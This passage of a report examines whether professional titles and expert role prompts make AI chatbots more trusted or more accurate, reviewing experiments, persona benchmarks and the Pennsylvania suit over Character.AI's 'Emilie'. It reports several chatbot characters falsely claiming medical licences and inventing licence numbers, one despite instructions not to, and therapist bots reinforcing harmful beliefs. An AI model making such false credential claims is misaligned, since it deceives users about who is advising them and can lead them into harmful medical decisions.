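Participants rated the human nurse above both AIs on every measure, but the AI nurse and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any. The experiment was large enough to make a substantial gain in credibility from the nurse label unlikely. Judging by the standard errors, calling the AI a nurse could have lowered credibility by about 0.2 points or raised it by probably no more than about 0.06. Relative to how much people's ratings varied, even that gain would be well below the white coat's effect on persuasiveness in Tohyama and colleagues' experiment.

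However, Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's familiarity may have made up for its lack of a medical label, or that people already think general AI systems know a lot about health. Each participant also saw only one source, so none could compare a specialist with a generalist side by side.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Half the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going straight to hospital with chest discomfort. The other half read surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice 0.20 points less credible in the cholesterol conversation and 0.48 points less credible in the chest discomfort one. This penalty did not differ significantly between the three sources, so there was no clear evidence that a respected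 title made people readier to accept surprising advice.

All the medical advice in those two conversations was accurate, including the surprising advice. A participant who doubted the reflux recommendation was doubting correct advice, so the experiment can't show whether the label "AI nurse" makes people accept mistakes. Participants were also judging what a fictional patient should do, so wrong answers had no consequences.

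The researchers removed anyone who could not correctly name the source. This presumably excluded people who skimmed the page and mistook the AI nurse for a human one, so the results leave out the people whom such a title is most likely to mislead.

The label did seem to matter to people sceptical of medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured this scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more strongly participants agreed, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was (correlation of 0.18). This relationship did not appear for ChatGPT, and sceptics tended to rate the human nurse as less benevolent.

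The researchers suggest that an AI nurse appeals to these people because it appears to have medical knowledge without belonging to the medical establishment. That would be the opposite of the legitimacy account, in which a role works better with an institution behind it. But the analysis was exploratory, and scepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's competence ratings. The finding is still worth following up because earlier research links this kind of scepticism to having no regular doctor and delaying visits. These patients may therefore have nobody else to correct an AI nurse's bad advice.

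### Doctor, nurse or student

Biro and colleagues also found no detectable effect on trust when they changed the rank in a chatbot's title, but their evidence is much weaker. They analysed data from 71 students at Clemson University, who spent up to 15 minutes asking Dr Sarah, Nurse Sarah or Nursing Student Sarah about blood pressure. The odds of trusting Dr Sarah were 0.86 times the odds of trusting Nurse Sarah (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 4.95).

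If 87% of the students who talked to Nurse Sarah trusted her, the same share as in the whole sample, the interval for the share who trusted Dr Sarah would run from about 48% to about 97%. A doctor's title could have greatly reduced trust in the chatbot or made almost everyone trust it, and the experiment might well have missed either effect.

Differences between the three personas were hard to detect, partly because nearly all the students trusted the chatbot and only nine did not. The researchers also reduced a seven-point scale to yes or no, so a student who "somewhat" trusted Sarah counted the same as one who trusted her completely. This hid any increase in trust among students who already leaned toward trusting her.

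The titles did not detectably change how much the students learned either, though those intervals were also wide. Students rated the chatbot as less usable when it was presented as a nursing student than as a nurse, even though a hidden experimenter sent prepared answers from the same list in every case. This may be a small sign that a low rank can make the same service seem worse.

Many students may not have cared who Sarah was supposed to be. Only four of the 71 greeted or addressed her at the start, and one of them remarked that "Nursing Student Sarah" was a strange name. Some typed fragments such as "high blood pressure", as they might into a search engine, and people who use a chatbot this way have little reason to think about its qualifications.

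### Experts compared with novices

Descriptions of expertise have much clearer effects when the alternative is a source that sounds incompetent. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) tried to explain why people preferred algorithms to human advisers in some experiments but not in others. They noticed that people tended to prefer the human when that person was a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", and the algorithm when the human was just another participant.

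They then produced both results themselves in two experiments that differed only in how they described the human and the algorithm. People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice in one and to the human's in the other. Statistical analysis suggested that the descriptions worked by changing how competent each adviser seemed.

People in these experiments could revise their decisions after seeing the advice, so the results are evidence about reliance as well as opinion. But competence may not fully explain them. In an experiment by Önkal and colleagues, which Hou and Jung list, people preferred a financial expert to a statistical model even though the two were described as equally good at predicting share prices.

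Krop, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Expertise, Humanness, and Congruence on Perceived Trust*, compared an expert AI with a mediocre one more directly. Participants in Germany imagined starting work as a manager at a toy factory, where a digital mentor called Erif would advise them. Some read that Erif was a specialised tool developed by the company's experts. Others read that it was a general tool developed by a trainee using data of average quality. The remaining participants read that Erif was a human colleague, either an expert or a newcomer.

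Participants had seven and a half minutes to read background documents, which was deliberately too little time. They then watched three videos in which Erif discussed a production line, a broken robot arm and a staffing decision. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to follow Erif's recommendations averaged 4.7 for the expert versions and 4.0 for the novice ones. Among the 35 people who read that Erif was an AI, the averages were 5.0 and 3.9.

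These numbers are not very reliable. Krop and colleagues dropped everyone who saw Erif dressed as a physician, after fewer than half of them recognised the costume, which left only 68 of the 103 participants in the analysis. Participants' willingness to follow one recommendation was also only loosely related to their willingness to follow the others, so the average is a poor measure of general readiness to follow Erif.

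The difference between 5.0 and 3.9 may be a sensible response to information about quality rather than misplaced deference. Participants had no reason to think the descriptions were false, and people should rely less on a tool if the company says a trainee built it from average data. The result does show that a developer could gain influence by making false claims about a tool's quality.

Wording can have an effect similar to that of a label. Mahmood and Huang (2022), in *Effects of Rhetorical Strategies and Skin Tones on Agent Persuasiveness*, had 59 people imagine surviving a plane crash in the New Mexico desert and rank nine items by importance. An animated agent then argued for a different order, one item at a time, and participants could change their lists. The expert version of the agent spoke fluently and addressed the participant as "you". The novice version said "um" and "I suppose",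 used badly formed sentences and paused five times as long.

People moved much closer to the expert's list than to the novice's. The correlation between the agent's ranking and the participant's final ranking averaged 0.74 with the expert and 0.53 with the novice. Unlike most research on titles, this measures what people did. But some of the difference probably came from better arguments, since the expert also gave more details and reasons.

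All three experiments compared an impressive source with a deliberately unimpressive one, so the gap could come largely from people marking down the unimpressive source. Hovland and Weiss's comparison of trusted and distrusted publications has the same limitation. For a developer who considers calling a chatbot "Dr Sarah", the alternative is usually a fluent chatbot with no title, rather than a stammering novice.

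### Titles that attract users and then disappoint them

A description that implies competence can also backfire once people have used the system. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) studied the short metaphors that designers use to present an AI, such as "toddler" or "shrewd executive". In the main experiment, 260 people planned a holiday with what they believed was an AI travel assistant. A hidden human wrote the replies without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen.

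Participants found the assistant more usable, and were more willing to cooperate with it and use it again, when the metaphor describing it implied low competence rather than high competence. A person was doing the assistant's work in both cases, so it was as capable as a human, but it still fell short of what the high-competence metaphors had led people to expect. A second study found that people's intention to adopt the system dropped quickly as the metaphor implied more competence.

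This supports the expectation account, but problems are unusually easy to notice in travel planning because users know what they asked for and can see whether the holiday matches it. Khadpe and colleagues also measured what people thought of the assistant, not whether they accepted its suggestions.

In their third study, people who had not yet used a system were more interested in trying one whose metaphor implied competence and warmth. Suppose a doctor's title draws 20% more people to a health chatbot but makes none of them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The chatbot would still mislead 20% more people. Whether they would be worse off depends on what they would have done otherwise, such as asking a pharmacist or relying on a worse website. Most research on advice would miss this possible harm, because an experiment that assigns everyone to a chatbot doesn't let people choose whether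 to use it.

### Labels on legal and financial advice

Another way to test a professional label is to compare text that carries the label with the same text unlabelled. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) collected answers from lawyers and ChatGPT to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. They asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Half of the participants knew whether a lawyer or an AI had written it.

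| Average confidence in acting on the advice | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers | 7.23 | 7.42 |
| Lawyers' answers | 6.74 | 7.30 |

People preferred the AI's answers to the lawyers' when they didn't know the source, and a second experiment with 78 people found the same. When they knew the source, the preference was no longer significant. Most of the change came from the lawyers' answers, which gained 0.56 points when labelled, while labelling the AI's answers did not lower their scores. However, the statistical evidence that labels affected the two kinds of answer differently was weak.

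Another 110 people could tell the two kinds of text apart more often than chance, with some help from the style. Only three of the AI's 18 answers in the first two experiments began with a false credential claim such as "As a lawyer", so these claims probably explain little of the AI's advantage. Schneiders and colleagues removed them for the recognition test.

No participant in that experiment saw an AI's answer under a lawyer's name. Kapadia and colleagues did swap labels in this way in their experiment on financial advice, which they also report in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026). Both papers appear to describe the same 285 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

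Averaged over all the writing styles, an expert label raised perceived quality by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no label. It also raised people's stated willingness to rely on the advice by 0.21, but the increase in trust (0.18) was not statistically significant. These effects are about as large as the white coat's effect on persuasiveness. A label that attributed the advice to an online community raised willingness to rely on it almost as much, by 0.19. Perhaps people liked knowing that the advice came from other humans, whether or not they were experts.

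The expert label raised quality ratings most when it was falsely attached to advice written in the style of an AI assistant. Ratings of that advice were 0.47 standard deviations higher with the expert label than with no label. Advice that already sounded like an expert gained little from any label. This suggests that a title adds less to a chatbot that already writes like a professional, but the comparison was exploratory and rests on roughly half of the 93 people who saw wrong labels.

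In the same data, people rated the AI-style text as more likely to mislead than the expert-style text when the label said AI, but mainly noticed differences in readability when it said expert. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people more vigilant and an expert label makes them more deferential. That would be worrying if people also deferred to wrong advice, but all the advice was sound, so this wasn't tested.

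Labels seemed to matter less when people could compare the texts. At the end of the experiment, participants ranked all three styles side by side. Of those who saw no labels, 47.8% ranked the expert style first, and there was no evidence that labels changed the order. Only 7% of participants said the source had influenced them. Participants may well have been right about the labels in this task, unlike Bickman's students, who misjudged the influence of a uniform. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so they don't have the protection of comparing texts.

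### Passing as a human professional

Unlike the label "AI nurse", the name "Nurse Dobson" doesn't disclose that a chatbot is a machine, and it could lead people to think that a licensed human is answering. Implying that a licensed human is answering is a much bigger claim than a specialist label, and there is stronger evidence that it affects people.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and attributed it to an AI, a human physician or a physician working with AI. People judged the advice less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to AI, even alongside a physician, and said they were less willing to follow it.

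People can think less of doctors who use AI, even for paperwork. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment with 1,276 adults. When participants learned that a physician used AI for administration, the physician's competence rating fell from 3.85 to 3.71, and willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32. Willingness fell further, to about 3.15, when the physician used AI for diagnosis or treatment.

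In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, too, participants rated the human nurse's advice 0.40 points more credible than the AI nurse's, but they rated the AI nurse's advice no more credible than ChatGPT's. This suggests that if calling a chatbot a nurse made it more credible, it would mostly be because people thought the nurse was human.

In Krop and colleagues' toy factory study, by contrast, people were about as willing to follow an expert AI as an expert human colleague. The setting may explain this, since people may see less need for a human when repairing a robot arm than when they have chest pain. The human advisers also differed, since Nurse Dobson was licensed and Erif's human version was only a colleague. To separate the effect of being human from the effect of a licence, a study would need to include an unlicensed human who gave the same health advice.

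These experiments used a survey to tell people who the source was. A chatbot presented as human also has to seem human during a conversation, and in one study it mostly failed to. In *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 212 people talk to a chatbot about their Covid-19 risk twice, about ten days apart. Some met "Dr. Alex", a board-certified lung specialist with a 2005 degree from the University of Pittsburgh. Others met "AI Dr. Alex", an algorithm developed at the same university, or a human doctor assisted by AI. All the participants were actually talking to simple scripted bots.

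Of the 69 people who supposedly talked to the human doctor, 54 thought they had talked to an AI, despite the doctor's detailed and entirely false credentials. The researchers suspect that people could tell because the bot answered after exactly two seconds and repeated much of the same advice in both sessions.

The failure makes it hard to tell from the experiment how much a human doctor's identity influences people. Comparing participants by the doctor they were assigned understates the identity's effect on those who believed it, because they were few and are mixed in with the many who didn't. Grouping participants by what they believed loses the benefit of random assignment, since people who took the bot for a human may have been more trusting to begin with.

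In a study by Chen and colleagues, patients said they were more willing to comply when a human or AI-assisted doctor remembered details such as their name and whether they had heart disease, but less willing when an AI doctor did so. The pattern was statistically significant only when the researchers grouped people by what they believed.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* reports that licensed mental health clinicians did no better than chance at telling AI-written psychological advice from expert advice. They gave higher ratings to the answers they thought experts had written. Believing that a human wrote the advice may have improved their opinion of it, or they may have assumed that the better answers came from experts. These explanations are difficult to separate because the clinicians formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer.

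The clinicians' guesses are still a reason not to rely on Chen and colleagues' reassuring result. Users saw through a scripted bot from 2020 largely because it behaved mechanically. Today's language models can vary their replies, and a developer can easily add a delay, so a false human identity would probably be far more convincing now.

### Labels and wrong advice

None of these experiments measured whether a title or label made people follow more wrong advice when they could have rejected it, though three came close.

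In Krop and colleagues' videos, Erif always ended by recommending something with a high risk of failure. People were more willing to follow this advice when they thought Erif was an expert, as you would expect if expert labels caused misplaced deference. But risky advice can still be right, and participants had too little time to understand the documents that might have helped them judge it. Erif also gave no safe advice for comparison, so the results don't show whether the label made people worse at recognising bad advice or just more willing to accept any advice.

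Mahmood and Huang's desert task included bad advice as a side effect of its design. The software generated the agent's ranking so that it always differed from the participant's. People who started with different lists therefore got different recommendations, which can't all have been correct. The expert-sounding agent still moved people toward its list more than the novice did. The researchers measured only how closely people agreed with the agent, not whether it made them worse off. Scoring the participants' first and final lists against a survival expert's would have shown this.

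The legal experiments probably included some errors too. When one question mentioned a "Road Traffic Offenses law", the AI treated this as a real statute, while the lawyer identified the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 as the likely source. In another case, the AI advised a homeowner to comply with the council's rules on the colour and material of a fence, but the lawyer explained that the usual planning requirements limit only a fence's height. Schneiders and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, so we cannot tell whether showing an answer's source made people more or less willing to act on the faulty ones.

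*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports overreliance among novices who learned that a game-playing AI was "superhuman". However, the evidence comes mainly from simulated players, which can suggest what to test but can't show how a label affects real people. The paper also reports that a study with 32 human players agreed with the simulations, but that sample is too small to support much of a conclusion about a label.

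Degachi and colleagues' experiment on coffee and heart health combined a change of persona with planted errors, but it varied writing style and had only 57 participants. A much larger test would not be difficult to run. Landrum and colleagues had about 500 people in each group, roughly enough to detect the nine-point rise estimated earlier for a white coat. They would have needed to make one recommendation wrong, give participants enough information to notice the error, and ask participants what they themselves would do.

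## Whether an expert role makes an AI's answers more accurate

If a larger experiment found that people are more likely to follow wrong advice from Dr Sarah than from a nameless chatbot, the developer could reply that Dr Sarah gives wrong advice less often. If that were true, the title would be informative, as a human doctor's is, and users would have good reason to defer more to Dr Sarah.

If an expert role doesn't make an AI's answers more accurate, people can't tell from the title which chatbot to believe, even if accepting more answers helps users of a chatbot whose accuracy is above the break-even point.

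### What a role prompt can and can't change

A language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training. A system prompt line such as "You are an emergency physician" doesn't change those numbers. It can affect which parts of its training the model draws on and how it words the answer, but it can't add knowledge of a drug interaction that was missing from the training data.

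Training a model on medical data does change its parameters. A developer can also connect the model to clinical sources, so that software looks up relevant passages in a prescribing guideline, for example, and adds them to the prompt. The model can then give the current dose even if it changed after training ended. Either method could make a chatbot better at medicine, but the developer would have to test whether it had.

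Users can't tell from the name "Dr Sarah" whether the developer has done any of this. The developer may not even have told the model about the role. If "Dr Sarah" appears only on the screen, it doesn't affect the accuracy of the answers. Tests of role prompts therefore examine a more favourable case, in which the model is told its role.

### Tests on factual questions

In the broadest test, no role made answers significantly more accurate than having no role at all. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, which covers subjects such as law, medicine and economics. The roles included 112 occupations, as well as relationships such as "mother". They later added newer models, for a total of nine, all with openly available parameters. Most roles made no significant difference,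 and a few lowered accuracy.

Matching the role to the subject barely helped. A "lawyer" role did better on legal questions than a role from another field, but on average a matching role raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, or about ten more right answers in 2,410.

Choosing the best of the 162 roles for each question with hindsight would have made accuracy much higher, but 162 attempts at a four-option question give many chances to be right by luck. When Zheng and colleagues trained software to choose the role in advance, it did little better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

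In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Answers varied more between personas than between rewordings, so a role evidently changes what a model writes. But it doesn't reliably make the answer more correct.

A newer study, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), found that expert roles lowered accuracy. It tested six models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a role correctly calculated that the probability of two dice totaling at least 3 is 35/36. In the role of a mathematics expert, the same model counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" and gave a wrong answer.

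Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions make the model focus more on following directions and less on recalling facts. They didn't test that mechanism directly, but it would explain why longer descriptions reduced accuracy more. It would also suggest that elaborate credential claims, like the neurosurgeon persona's, make answers less accurate.

If a role prompt lowers a chatbot's accuracy by a few points, the drop can cancel the benefit of a costume that makes people readier to accept advice. With a chatbot that is right 71.6% of the time on questions with two possible answers, users would end up right 67.2% of the time without the invented costume from the first section and 68.6% with it. If the role prompt also cut the chatbot's accuracy to 68.0%, that gain would disappear. If it cut accuracy to 66.3%, users would do slightly worse than with the plain chatbot.

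*Principled Personas* (2025) reported more favourable results for expert roles, which often improved performance or left it unchanged and only occasionally reduced it. But irrelevant details in the prompt, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested. In a persona such as "Dr Sarah", the name may therefore reduce accuracy even if the title improves it.

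Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what people ask a professional. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. Plain prompting did better than expert roles on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology, which called for short explanations in ordinary language. Laypeople are likely to ask a legal or financial chatbot this sort of question.

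Most of this evidence comes from models weaker than today's best, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Still, developers have little published support for claiming, without a test, that a role makes a current model more accurate.

### A large gain in the emergency department

The biggest exception comes from medicine. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with medical training, adding only a sentence that began "You are a" and named a role. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Assigning the role of an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases.

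Twenty points is a huge effect for one sentence, but it may not come from better medical judgement. The medical roles also made models more likely to classify a case as an emergency, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. If every patient in a group needs emergency care, a model that classifies cases as emergencies 21 points more often will score 21 points higher, even if it is no better at telling serious cases from mild ones. The same tendency would lower its score on routine cases. The role would then have made the model readier to call any case an emergency, much as a costume can make users readier to accept all advice.

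Abdullahi and colleagues did not separate these two explanations or test a family doctor persona, which might have done better on routine cases. A hospital may want a persona that leans toward emergency care for possible strokes, since missing one is much worse than an unnecessary trip. For someone at home with a mild headache, the same persona could give worse advice than the plain model.

### Better-sounding answers

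Roles more clearly affect how an answer is written. In another part of their study, Hu and colleagues had a language model grade open-ended replies out of ten. Long expert roles raised scores by 0.60 in science and engineering and by 0.65 in extracting information from text, but lowered them by 0.65 in coding. The researchers say the science role added no new facts but led the model to use a more structured format, which the grader scored higher.

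A polished, expert manner is itself an authority cue, so a role prompt could make users defer more even if they never see the expert title. To avoid losing accuracy, Hu and colleagues trained models to apply an expert role only when it improved the answer. This preserved accuracy on factual questions but doesn't address whether the remaining expert style makes users too trusting.

A role can also change what a model refuses to do. On one test, models refused 53.2% of attempts to extract harmful content, and 70.9% when told to act as a "safety monitor". That role spelled out a concern with safety, so the result doesn't show that a doctor persona would refuse more.

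Telling a model to act as a cautious professional is less dependable. In the triage experiment, one model classified 72% of cases as emergencies when told to act as a "cautious" emergency physician and 69% when told to act as a "bold" one. Another classified 85% as emergencies with the cautious role and 87% with the bold one. The differences were small, but their direction depended on the model, so a developer can't assume that the word "cautious" will make a model's advice more cautious.

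Clinicians tended to prefer the medical roles' answers to risky patient questions. When they were at least 50% confident in their choice, they judged the medical role's answer safer 77.5% of the time. This is weak evidence because the three clinicians also co-wrote the study, and they compared only answers on which three language-model judges had agreed. When they compared the models' reasoning in triage, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements. If experienced doctors struggle to tell which role reasoned better, patients will probably struggle more.

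### A plain AI can deserve deference

None of this is a reason to ignore AI advice. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). In the test, a doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask for every further detail or test result. A separate AI holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for, and another compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

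In the October 2026 results, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

MAI-DxO simulates a panel of five doctors, so its result might seem to support expert roles. In the 2025 version, a single model played all five. "Dr. Hypothesis" kept a ranked list of likely diseases, "Dr. Challenger" looked for evidence against the leading one, and "Dr. Stewardship" argued against expensive tests of little value. Of the other two, one chose tests and the other checked the panel's work.

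Each of these characters also had a job, however, and the jobs may explain the improved accuracy. To find out whether the title "Dr." helped, researchers would have to give a model the same five tasks without it. The system also combined several responses and estimated the cost of tests between rounds.

The underlying models did very well without the panel. The figures below for o3 come from Nori and colleagues, and those for the other models come from a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026).

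| Model | Hard cases, plain prompt | Hard cases, simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6% | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on spending on tests |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |

The plain prompt for o3 began "You are a diagnostic assistant" and explained how to ask questions and order tests, without giving it a human title. With a similarly short prompt, GPT-5 was right more than twice as often as physicians who had reference materials. On the emergency cases, the panel made little difference to GPT-5's score, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

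So on these cases, a person who believed the plain model over a generalist would usually have been right, and the model's lack of an expert title would have been no reason to trust it less. But specialists or teams normally handle such cases, and Microsoft compared its system only with individual generalists. The simulation also couldn't test whether patients would have fared better. Someone using a chatbot at home can't order a biopsy and may leave out a symptom that a clinician would notice.

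Research on real cases suggests the same. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The tests included diagnosing actual emergency patients from the information available at three points between arrival and admission. But even the plain GPT-5 was wrong in about a fifth of Microsoft's hard cases, and patients would have had trouble telling which ones.

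### When a title would carry information

A title is informative only if chatbots that have it are more accurate than chatbots that don't. If half of all health chatbots were right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, a chatbot picked at random would be right 75% of the time on average. If 80% of the better chatbots and 20% of the worse ones used "Dr", chatbots with the title would be right 84% of the time on average, and those without it 66%. Users would then have good reason to give the title some weight.

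If both groups use the title equally often, users can expect 75% whether or not a chatbot has it. That is closer to the present situation, because the developer of a poor chatbot can use "Dr" as easily as the developer of a good one and has as much to gain from it. The title would be informative only if someone kept it off chatbots that hadn't passed a relevant test. Even then, "Dr" would suggest a human qualification that the AI lacks, so a specialist label would be a more honest way to show that a chatbot had passed.

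Users also need to know which questions the test covered. Microsoft's panel raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by about 15 points on hard cases but made no noticeable difference on emergency cases. A label advertising the panel would give users a reason to defer more on hard cases but not on emergency ones.

Specialist training doesn't guarantee improvement in every area either. Hu and colleagues found that two models trained to imitate another model's reasoning refused none of the harmful requests in their safety tests, whatever role they were given. The researchers say the added training erased the refusals that the original models had learned. A developer could truthfully describe such a model as specially trained, and users might wrongly conclude that it was safer.

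Sometimes the name of the underlying model would be more useful than any role. On Microsoft's hard cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its panel of five "doctors" scored about ten points lower than GPT-5 with a short prompt and no title.

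## AI doctors, therapists and priests in public use

On some popular platforms, users can create a chatbot doctor by typing a short description, and other people can then talk to it without the chatbot having passed any test. One such character led to a lawsuit in Pennsylvania that gives an unusually detailed record of a deployed medical persona's claims.

### Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie"

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk to AI characters. It has over 20 million monthly users and over 18 million user-made characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The department filed the petition on 1 May 2026 on behalf of the State Board of Medicine against the platform's owner, Character Technologies. The account below is the state's, and a state investigator signed a statement that the facts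 were true to the best of his knowledge.

The investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry", which brought up many characters. He picked Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could do the assessment, to see if medication might help, and the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor."

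The character also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with the UK's medical regulator. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, the character claimed to be licensed there too, said it had spent time in Philadelphia and gave an invalid licence number.

In this case, asking for credentials left the investigator with more false evidence than if he had never asked, though it is a sensible way to check a stranger who claims to be a doctor.

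Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids people without a medical licence to practise medicine or present themselves as authorised to do so, including by using a title. The state argues that the company broke this law through the character's title and false licence number. It wants the court to order the company to stop, and said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply before a final ruling.

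Under the Act, the state could win without proving that anyone was injured, that any user followed Emilie's advice, or that the title was the reason they did. The petition reports about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie by mid-April, but it doesn't define an interaction or estimate how many of these users wanted medical help. Some may have read "You are her patient" as the opening of a story.

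That is roughly the company's position. In *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, White (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment on the suit but said the platform already had disclaimers telling users that characters were not real and "should be treated as fiction". The law firm Dechert notes that a user, not the company, created Emilie. Even so, the company's model presumably made up a Pennsylvania licence when the investigator asked for one.

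Character.AI announced on 12 October that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, warned the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address unresolved regulatory, safety and privacy issues. These included chatbots posing as doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states reserved their right to object but did not formally oppose a sale.

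A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI with a bid of over $32 million and plans to keep the platform running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. Pennsylvania's claims apparently remain untested in court. Existing users will keep access to their characters, but any order the state wins against Character Technologies may not bind the new owner.

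### False licence numbers on five other sites

Other AI characters have behaved as Emilie did. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, June 2026) reports a similar test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter gave chatbots lists of hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed professionals in the same test, so language models do not inevitably make false credential claims.

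Some of the characters already existed. More than 37,000 people had engaged with "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie. It suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, asked about family history and claimed to have practised for five years. A careful user might have been suspicious of its licence number, "12345", but would have had no such reason to doubt Emilie's, PS306189.

On Replika and Nomi, the reporter had to create the character. The Replika character at first said it couldn't give medical advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

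A ready-made character such as Dr. Jenna is more likely to mislead people about who is advising them than a chatbot they have told to be a doctor, because they have only the character's profile to go on. But if Nass and Moon are right that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, a title could still influence the user who made it up.

Kindroid told Spotlight PA that a character set up as a physician produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role" and cannot look anything up in the state's registry. This fairly describes how language models work, but few users are likely to think of it when they see a specific number.

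Kindroid and Replika both said they do not offer medical services. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that disclaimers get through to people who look up their symptoms with AI much as they would with a search engine. Kraschnewski had co-authored a study in which physicians judged the diagnoses from common language models accurate about 76% of the time.

At that accuracy, the hypothetical costume from the first section would help users slightly if all mistakes were equally bad, but harm them if following wrong advice did five times as much damage as not following right advice. Companion characters may well be less accurate than the models in Kraschnewski's study.

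Spotlight PA's test shows that false licence claims were easy to get from several companies' products in mid-2026. It didn't measure how often ordinary users come across them, because the reporter sought out popular role-playing sites and then asked for a licence. Pennsylvania's complaint system received only 18 complaints about chatbots between February and May, but people who believe a false licence claim have no reason to complain.

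### Therapist characters

More than a year earlier, in early 2025, the American Psychological Association had urged the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate similar chatbots that posed as therapists. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, cited lawsuits in which two families alleged that Character.AI had contributed to harm to their teenage children, one of whom had died by suicide. He was particularly worried that the characters reinforced harmful beliefs that a trained therapist would have challenged.

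A chatbot can do this without a title. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT mostly endorsed people's existing plans. A therapist's title could plausibly make this worse if users took the agreement for a professional's considered opinion, but the complaints don't test that. Misplaced deference is also hard to measure in therapy, because there is often no single right answer to compare with the advice.

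In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked regulators to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The federation had made a character on Meta's platform and instructed it not to claim a licence, but the character reportedly claimed one anyway. If so, platforms can't prevent false credential claims just by policing users' character descriptions.

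Texas has also investigated Character.AI over chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Seven states have gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

### Doctors in social media videos

People scrolling through TikTok may not realise that a doctor they see is AI-generated, whereas Character.AI users know they have opened an AI app. In 2025, the security company ESET described more than 20 TikTok and Instagram accounts on which AI-generated doctors promoted supplements and other products. One of these doctors claimed 13 years' experience as a gynaecologist, but ESET traced the avatar to an app's library of ready-made avatars.

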